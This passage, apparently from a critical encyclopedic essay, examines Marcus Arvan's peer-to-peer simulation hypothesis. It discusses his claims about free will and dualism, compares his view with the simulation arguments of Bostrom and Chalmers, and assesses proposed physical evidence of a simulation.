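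Orderly brain behaviour alone would not confirm this, because ordinary neuroscience also predicts it. Researchers would have to show that events in a brain depart from the probabilities quantum mechanics gives for them, which nobody can calculate for a whole brain. Arvan suggests simulating a brain on a supercomputer, after checking that the simulation captures everything relevant about real neurons. But a simulated brain follows whatever physics its programmers give it, so it couldn't reveal that living brains break the quantum rules, though experiments on living neurons could in principle.

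Arvan also allows that any violation could appear to have a physical cause, such as a strange feedback mechanism in the brain. His reason, given in 2015, is that whichever timeline our minds choose will contain some physical explanation. This makes the prediction much harder to test. He would count a violation in his favour whether or not scientists found a physical cause for it, although a physical cause would leave nothing for the outside choice to explain. He never says how large a violation should be, so if scientists found none, he could say that it was too subtle to detect. He describes the prediction as falsifiable, but for that he would need to specify a minimum size for the violation and where in the brain to look for it.

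On the Brains blog, Arvan wrote that if human brains showed the effect and animal brains did not, we would have strong reasons to think that animals lack conscious minds. That follows only if every conscious mind makes free choices, because an animal that felt pain but never chose freely would not show the effect.

By 2015, Arvan thought that the feedback mechanism "appears to have been observed". He cited the physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, whose Orch-OR theory ties consciousness to quantum events in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells. He also linked to a January 2014 news report about quantum vibrations in microtubules. Quantum theories of mind were a minority view at the time. *The Relativity of Existence* (2012) mentions the argument that such theories are disproved by decoherence, the process by which contact with the surroundings destroys the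 interference between parts of a superposition.

Even if the vibrations are real and last a long time, they don't support Arvan's prediction. Quantum vibrations obey quantum mechanics, whereas his prediction requires brain events that violate its probabilities. Penrose and Hameroff do propose a new law of collapse, but detecting vibrations doesn't test that law.

### Whether the players are free

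Arvan raises the objection that the game comparison only moves the problem of free will up a level, since people who play *Halo* live in our world, where physical laws may determine what they do with the controller. He replies that we can never know the answer. He says the evidence supports only the claim that our minds are either entirely free or determined by non-physical laws. He also considers whether the players' world would need its own hardware, and so on without end. He thinks it might, and points to eternal inflation, a theory in cosmology in which universes endlessly give rise to others.

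This reply is candid but concedes a great deal, because the second possibility is just determinism with different laws. Testing the brain prediction couldn't show which possibility is true, since minds under non-physical laws would also leave non-random traces. Even so, in *"A New Theory of Free Will" and the Peer-to-Peer Simulation Hypothesis* (2014), a post for the blog Flickers of Freedom, Arvan presented the theory as a new solution to the problem of free will.

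In 2015, Arvan went further and wrote that we "probably have true libertarian free will". He gave three reasons: dualism is probably true, there is no reason to think that laws determine what non-physical minds do, and there are reasons to think that such minds are *causa sui*, or causes of themselves. He didn't give the reasons for this last claim. As for the second, if we know nothing about the laws of non-physical minds, we have no more reason to think that there are none than to think that there are some.

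A thought experiment in Chalmers's *How Cartesian Dualism Might Have Been True* (1990) shows that dualism does not guarantee free will. Chalmers imagined simulated beings that move through a simulated environment while a program models their thoughts and decisions. If that program ran separately from the environment's physics, the beings' minds would be non-physical by the standards of their own world, but the program would still determine what they did.

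An older worry about libertarian free will is that a choice looks like luck if nothing determines it, not even the person's own character and reasons. Arvan's claim that minds choose *ex nihilo*, out of nothing, raises this worry, and moving the choice outside the physical world does not answer it.

### The price of dualism

Many philosophers would reject the theory simply because it needs non-physical minds. Arvan replies that the main interpretations of quantum mechanics all include things nobody can observe, and that those in his theory are justified because they explain more. He also cites the philosopher William Lycan, who is a physicalist but thinks nobody has made a convincing case against dualism.

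Arvan then offers what he calls the first explanation of why dualism is true. An engineer can find out whether a bridge needs a certain arch by building a model and seeing whether it stands. Arvan argues that online games are our only working models of a world like ours, and that every one needs both software, which holds the possible events, and hardware, which reads them. He concludes that any world like ours probably needs both physical information and something distinct that reads it, which in our case is consciousness.

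By the bridge test, though, the players are unnecessary. A game can run with the computer controlling every character, so a simulated world needs hardware but no minds outside it. The hardware is a physical machine. The software is a physical pattern on a disc or chip, and is non-physical only from the characters' point of view. A physicalist could accept that we live in such a game and still hold that everything, including the players, is physical in the world that contains the machine.

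### Why we puzzle over mind, time and identity

Arvan also claims to explain why certain philosophical problems arise. He imagines "Halo Scientists" who live inside the video game Halo and study its physics. They would feel that their science left out their own point of view, and they would be right, because that point of view depends on a console outside their world. They would wonder whether time really passes or all times exist together, since the disc holds every event at once and the console plays them in order. They would also suspect that something beyond body and memory makes a soldier who steps out of a teleporter the same person who stepped in. On Arvan's account they would be right about this too, because the same player is still holding the controller.

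The "meta-problem" manuscript applies the hypothesis to Chalmers's puzzle about consciousness. Chalmers considered eleven answers, one of which is that the brain models its own states in a way that makes them seem mysterious. Arvan argues that his own answer and all eleven of these rest mostly on conjecture, but that his explains far more. He grants that it may fail to explain what seeing red is like, but says that many of the eleven have the same problem.

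The argument is weak because it doesn't explain how the hardware could make anyone puzzled about consciousness. Every program runs on hardware outside what the program represents, yet chess programs don't produce reports of a mystery about their own point of view. For a Halo Scientist to write a paper on consciousness, something in the scientist's simulated brain has to produce the thought, and an account of that would look much like one of Chalmers's eleven accounts. The network makes no difference, since a game on a single computer also runs on hardware outside the game world.

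Arvan's multiverse makes the difficulty worse. On the Brains blog, Arvan counted it an advantage that our minds follow only one path and don't populate the other timelines. But those timelines would contain bodies and brains like ours without minds, and some would write papers about the mystery of consciousness. If each timeline is causally closed, physical causes fully explain why they write those papers. The same kind of explanation would then apply to the papers in our timeline.

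## Whether there is reason to think we live in such a simulation

Arvan often mentions Bostrom's simulation argument alongside his own hypothesis. But Bostrom and Arvan reason differently and have different kinds of simulated people in mind. Someone could accept all of Bostrom's argument and still have little reason to believe Arvan's hypothesis.

### Bostrom's count

Bostrom's argument, published in 2003, starts from a possible future. A civilisation that survives long enough might have enormous computing power and use a little of it to run ancestor simulations, which are detailed simulations of its own past, including the people. If a few civilisations did this many times over, simulated people would greatly outnumber the people in the original histories. Bostrom concludes that at least one of these statements is true:

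- Almost no civilisations like ours reach that stage.
- Almost none of the civilisations that reach it want to run ancestor simulations.
- Almost everyone with experiences like ours is simulated.

The fraction of people with experiences like ours who are simulated is

f_sim = f_p f_1 N / (f_p f_1 N + 1).

Here f_p is the fraction of human-like civilisations that reach the advanced stage, f_1 is the fraction of those interested in running ancestor simulations, and N is the average number of simulations an interested civilisation runs. The formula assumes that each simulation contains about as many people as one real history.

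If f_p = 0.1, f_1 = 0.1 and N = 1,000, then ten of every 100 civilisations reach the advanced stage, and one of those ten runs 1,000 simulations. That makes 1,000 simulated histories for every 100 real ones, so f_sim is 10/11, or about 91%. If only one advanced civilisation in 10,000 were interested in running simulations, f_sim would be about 1%.

Bostrom then uses an indifference principle to turn this fraction into a probability. If 91% of people with experiences like yours are simulated, and you have no other evidence about which group you belong to, you should be 91% confident that you are simulated. This step matters only if the third statement is true. Bostrom concludes only that one of the three statements holds, and he suggested dividing our confidence roughly evenly among them. Arvan overstated this conclusion in 2015 when he wrote that Bostrom argues we are probably living in a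 simulation.

The argument also needs substrate independence, the assumption that conscious states can arise in suitable computers as well as in living brains. Bostrom assumes this and says the argument needs only a modest version, in which copying a brain's computations in fine detail, perhaps down to each synapse, would produce experience. If that is false, the simulations contain no conscious beings for the argument to count.

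### Arvan's inference from explanation

Arvan argues by inference to the best explanation, not by counting people. In such an inference, we believe a hypothesis because it accounts for what we observe better than its rivals do. In the "meta-problem" manuscript, Arvan asks whether there is any evidence for a simulation beyond Bostrom's "probabilistic speculation". He answers by citing the seven hypotheses behind his theory of free will and the long list of puzzling features that a peer-to-peer simulation would explain. In 2014, Arvan said the case was not proof.

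This kind of inference depends on how well the network matches quantum mechanics, and so far the match is loose. It also depends on how plausible the network was to begin with. Suppose someone put the probability that such a network exists at one in a million, then decided that quantum behaviour was a thousand times more likely with the network than without it. They should then raise that probability to about one in a thousand.

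Bostrom's argument that simulations could be common does not give Arvan's hypothesis a higher starting probability, because it concerns a different kind of simulated person. The people Bostrom counts are software, and the computation itself produces their minds. Arvan's people are more like players, whose minds are outside the simulated world and receive it from the network. If we were the simulated people in Bostrom's third statement, Arvan would be wrong about what our minds are.

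Simulated people would also be harder to multiply under Arvan's hypothesis, because each needs a mind outside the simulation, while programmers can easily copy people made only of software. A thousand simulations of a world with eight billion people would need eight trillion players, unless the same players lived many lives.

Ancestor simulations would also make Arvan's explanation of physics unnecessary. They copy the simulators' own past, so their quantum mechanics would come from the simulators' world, however the computers were linked. Arvan could avoid this by supposing that the players' world has quite different laws, but then he couldn't use Bostrom's argument to show that simulations are common there, because Bostrom reasons from what our physics would let our descendants build.

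Bostrom's argument also does not favour any particular type of network. Arvan expects a peer-to-peer network because of the number of players, but a simulation whose inhabitants are all software has no players to connect.

### Chalmers and the Matrix

*The Matrix as Metaphysics* (Chalmers 2003) describes a position between Bostrom's and Arvan's. In the film *The Matrix*, people's bodies float in pods while a computer feeds their brains a simulated world. Chalmers's Matrix Hypothesis is that an artificially designed simulation of a world has always supplied our minds' inputs and received their outputs.

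Philosophers usually treat the idea that we live in a simulation as a sceptical scenario, in which most of our beliefs would be false. Chalmers argues that it is a claim about the underlying nature of reality. On his view, if we live in a simulation, physical processes consist of computation, beings outside physical space and time created the physical world, and our minds are outside that world but interact with it. Tables would still exist, just as they do if quantum mechanics is true. Someone who has always lived in a matrix and thinks "I am in Tucson" may well be right, because they have only ever used the name for a place in the simulated world.

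This is close to Arvan's picture, and it helps him answer the objection that his hypothesis would make everyday life an illusion. But Chalmers argues only that the Matrix Hypothesis is coherent and that we can't rule it out. That hypothesis doesn't require a particular network or free choices, and the minds outside the simulation could be ordinary brains.

Chalmers mentions Bostrom's argument as a reason to take the Matrix Hypothesis seriously. But in a later paper, *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, Chalmers (2024) says that counting simulations tends to support those in which the brains are part of the program, because these are probably easier to build in large numbers than simulations with biological brains attached. Simulations whose brains are part of the program leave no place for Arvan's players.

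### Arvan's own doubts

In *Two New Doubts About Simulation Arguments* (2021), Summers and Arvan challenge both Bostrom's argument and attempts to explain physics by supposing that we live in a simulation. They name Arvan's 2014 proposal as one of those attempts.

They begin with panpsychism, here the view that consciousness or its ingredients are as basic to matter as mass or charge, and with a related theory, panqualityism. According to panqualityism, qualities such as redness and greenness pervade the physical world, whether or not anyone experiences them. On this view, grass really is green, and its greenness is more than the light it reflects.

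If either theory is true, a digital computer may represent these properties without having them. Summers and Arvan point out that the mercury in a real thermometer expands, while in a digital simulation only the numbers representing its expansion change. They cite evidence that brains work partly by continuous physical changes, such as those in the size of nerve signals and in the electric fields around nerve cells. A digital copy of a brain might therefore have no experiences, or only incoherent ones.

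The simulators could try analogue computers, which work with continuous physical quantities, but existing ones use only a few, such as voltage and frequency. Summers and Arvan suspect that a machine with every physical property that matters to experience would be a brain. If so, we may be able to live in a simulation only as real brains connected to a simulated world.

Summers and Arvan doubt that an advanced civilisation would connect many brains to simulated lives like ours. People mostly use virtual worlds to be heroes or wizards, while real lives contain a lot of boredom and suffering, and players can normally quit. Such a civilisation would probably also be too morally advanced to trap people in a simulation. Summers and Arvan apply the same reasoning to physics. If we were brains in vats, we would probably experience a world with magic or superpowers, so even if a simulation could explain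 quantum mechanics, it is unlikely to be the true explanation.

The argument about motives is the weaker part. In 2013, one of Arvan's examples of a simulated world was *The Sims*, a popular game about ordinary domestic life. The preference for magic also matters little to the version of the hypothesis in *Glitches*, where quantum effects are side effects of programmers' shortcuts. A game with magic would have the same side effects if it ran on the same network. At one point Summers and Arvan call the probability that we are simulated "immeasurably small", but guesses about what unknown simulators would enjoy can't support such a strong claim.

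The argument also depends on panpsychism or panqualityism being true, which Summers and Arvan don't claim. They accept that digital minds might be conscious even if one of these views is correct. A computer is made of matter too, so if panpsychism is true, its parts also have whatever consciousness is built from. Those parts would still have to combine into experiences like ours, and nobody knows how the parts of a brain do that.

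The paper doesn't strictly contradict the P2P Hypothesis. The one kind of simulation it leaves open has minds outside the simulated world, as Arvan's does, though those minds have brains. Arvan could also say that nobody put our minds into the simulation, so the simulators' motives don't matter. But this reply fits his 2013 version, in which minds only read a stored world, better than his later version, which has programmers and game design. Arvan returns to the hypothesis in *Glitches*, which came after these doubts appeared online.

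Summers and Arvan also dispute Chalmers's claim that life in a matrix would involve little error. If digital people aren't conscious, a brain in a vat might be the only conscious being in its world, and its beliefs about other people's pain would be false. They allow that "other people feel pain" could still be true if "pain" refers only to how simulated people function. The worry is less serious for Arvan's hypothesis, in which each person has a separate mind outside the simulation.

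### A world that only resembles a simulation

Summers and Arvan, citing Arvan's 2013 paper, suggest the simpler hypothesis that we may live in an unsimulated world that is "functionally analogous to a simulation without being one". Such a world would work like a simulation without anyone having built it.

The P2P Hypothesis is ambiguous about whether the universe is an actual computer simulation or only has the structure of one. In 2014, Arvan wrote of a universe "structurally identical" to a peer-to-peer simulation. Taken literally, that requires many interacting versions of the world with no master copy, but not computers or anyone who built them. The quantum explanations in the 2014 paper would work equally well on this reading, because they use only the versions and the messages between them.

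Part of the explanation in *Glitches* doesn't carry over to the simpler hypothesis, however. *Glitches* attributes the versions' behavior to programmers who want a believable world and have limited computing power. Without programmers, the dead reckoning and path blending become laws of nature that need their own explanation. Arvan can therefore drop the simulators and explain less, or keep them and defend the claim that they exist.

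In 2016, the philosopher Michael Huemer argued that brain-in-a-vat theories explain our experiences badly because a computer could feed a brain almost any experiences. His objection also applies to the version of Arvan's hypothesis with simulators. The hypothesis explains our experiences better if the network can produce only a quantum-like world. But each time Arvan adjusts the network's rules to fit a known result, his hypothesis becomes more like the theories Huemer criticises.

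### Whether software could be conscious

Bostrom's count depends on substrate independence, which Chalmers and the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith have recently debated. Chalmers has put the probability that we live in some kind of simulation at about 25%. In *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy* (2023), Godfrey-Smith does not take the possibility seriously.

Godfrey-Smith thinks that experience depends on physical details of the brain that computers don't share. Besides the electrical spikes that nerve cells send to one another, brains have slower electrical rhythms that spread across large areas. The two affect each other, and a spike that comes slightly earlier or later can join a different group of active cells. A computer could simulate these rhythms, but Godfrey-Smith argues that a conscious system would need to contain the rhythms themselves, or something physically similar.

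Godfrey-Smith also challenges a popular thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's neurons one by one with artificial parts. The argument is that if the person's behaviour never changed, it would be strange for their experience to fade. Godfrey-Smith replies that behaviour would change, at first only by milliseconds or millimetres, so we can't assume that experience would stay the same.

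Chalmers answers that a simulated person only has to be humanlike, not a perfect copy of anyone. Brains are noisy, so they can't depend on a neuron firing at exactly the right femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second). He adds that the parts of a computer really affect one another, so a simulation could have the same pattern of causes as the brain's rhythms at some level of abstraction. He and Godfrey-Smith disagree about which level matters for consciousness.

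Chalmers's point about noise addresses the worry about exact timing, but it doesn't show that the pattern alone is enough for experience. He accepts that the biological view could be right, but argues that even a sceptic should give a 10% chance that conscious simulated people are possible and a 10% chance that someone would make many of them. If the two are independent, there is at least a 1% chance that most humanlike beings are simulated. The 10% figures are illustrative, and Godfrey-Smith could choose much lower ones.

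Neither Chalmers's view nor Godfrey-Smith's gives Arvan's hypothesis much support. If Chalmers is right, most simulated people could be software with no outside players. If Godfrey-Smith is right, a simulation would need living brains, which he thinks would take too many resources to maintain in large numbers. Arvan's non-physical minds might not need those resources, but nobody has an argument that many such minds are connected to simulations.

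### Signs in physics

Arvan has also pointed to possible physical signs of a simulation. In 2013, he predicted that space and time should have a lattice structure, like a grid, because computer simulations seem to need one. He cited the physicists Silas Beane, Zohreh Davoudi and Martin Savage, who had asked in 2012 what we would observe if our universe were a calculation on a cubic grid. Physicists already use such grids to calculate how quarks behave.

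A grid would limit the energy of particles, because it can't carry waves much shorter than the gap between its points. It would also have preferred directions, which might show up in the directions from which the most energetic cosmic rays (particles from space) reach Earth. Beane, Davoudi and Savage calculated from the highest observed cosmic-ray energies that the gap would have to be smaller than about 2 × 10⁻²⁷ metres.

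Arvan treats an upper limit on the energy of cosmic rays as a possible sign of the grid. But physicists expect very energetic cosmic rays to be rare even without a grid, because they lose energy when they collide with the faint radiation left over from the early universe. The directions the rays come from are a better test, and nobody has found the pattern a cubic grid would produce. Even finding a grid would not prove that we are simulated, since space could be grainy without a computer running it.

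In 2015, Arvan gave another reason to expect a smallest length. He thought a simulated world must have a minimum distance because the pits that store data on a DVD have gaps between them. But those gaps don't set distances in the simulated world, since the same disc could hold a map of an atom or of a galaxy. A digital world's resolution depends on how many digits the program uses for each position.

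A second sign concerns the holographic principle. In 2013, Arvan wrote that its only distinctive prediction "may have already been verified". The physicist Craig Hogan had predicted a tiny jitter in space, and a gravitational-wave detector in Germany had picked up noise that nobody could explain. Researchers at Fermilab, a physics laboratory near Chicago, then built the Holometer to look for the jitter. Its two laser instruments, each with arms about 40 metres long, sat side by side so that a jitter in space would shake both in step. In 2015, the team reported finding no such jitter and ruling out Hogan's original model.

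This removes the evidence Arvan cited for the holographic principle, but it doesn't refute the principle, because Hogan's jitter was only one speculative consequence of it. By 2021, Summers and Arvan accepted that the principle had no experimental support. In 2015, Arvan had also linked to a news report saying that computer calculations supported the principle. Those calculations compared two mathematical descriptions of a black hole in a model universe quite unlike ours. The two descriptions agreed, which supports the mathematics, but the calculations didn't involve any observation of our universe.

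The third sign comes from the physicist James Gates, who found error-correcting codes in equations related to string theory. Computers use such codes to repair damaged messages. A simple one sends each digit three times, so if 111 arrives as 101, the receiver can tell that the digit was 1. Arvan connected Gates's finding with the error correction that a peer-to-peer simulation would need.

Gates and his colleagues were studying supersymmetry, a proposed relation between two families of particles that experiments have not confirmed. They drew its equations as diagrams of points and lines, and used the codes to determine which points they could merge without making the equations inconsistent. Nothing in the diagrams sends or repairs messages. Arvan also uses "error correction" for two different tasks. Codes like Gates's restore damaged messages, whereas a peer-to-peer game has to reconcile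 differences between the machines' versions of the game, which can arise even when every message arrives intact.

In the "meta-problem" manuscript, Arvan adds the speed of light to the list. He cites Eric Grange's argument that limited bandwidth in a peer-to-peer network would impose a maximum speed. This argument is hard to combine with the best peer-to-peer explanation of entanglement, in which messages between machines don't have to cross simulated space. The network would need one rule for ordinary signals and another for entangled particles.

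None of these signs would favour a peer-to-peer simulation over one on a dedicated server. A simulation on a server can also use a grid, store its world on a surface, correct errors in its messages and run short of bandwidth. Evidence for Arvan's version would have to be something that results from having no master copy.

### Limits on the simulators' computers

There are two recent arguments that nobody could simulate our universe. In 2025, the astrophysicist Franco Vazza calculated the energy needed to simulate the visible universe, the Earth alone, or the Earth at low resolution. He concluded that simulators with our laws of physics could not simulate even the low-resolution Earth. This counts against Bostrom's ancestor simulations more than Arvan's network, because Vazza allows that simulators in a universe with very different physics might manage it. Bostrom could reply that a simulation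 needs only enough detail to convince the people in it.

Mir Faizal and colleagues argued the same year that no computer, whatever physics it obeyed, could simulate our universe. They relied on results such as Gödel's theorem, by which any consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable. They inferred that a complete account of physics must go beyond what any algorithm can produce. But a computer can simulate a world without being able to prove every truth about it. In the Game of Life, a simple program in which cells on a grid switch on and off, each step is easy to compute, although no general method can predict whether a given pattern will eventually die out.

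Arvan can therefore place his network in a world with whatever physics it needs. But we then know nothing about how common such networks are in that world, or whether anyone there would build one.
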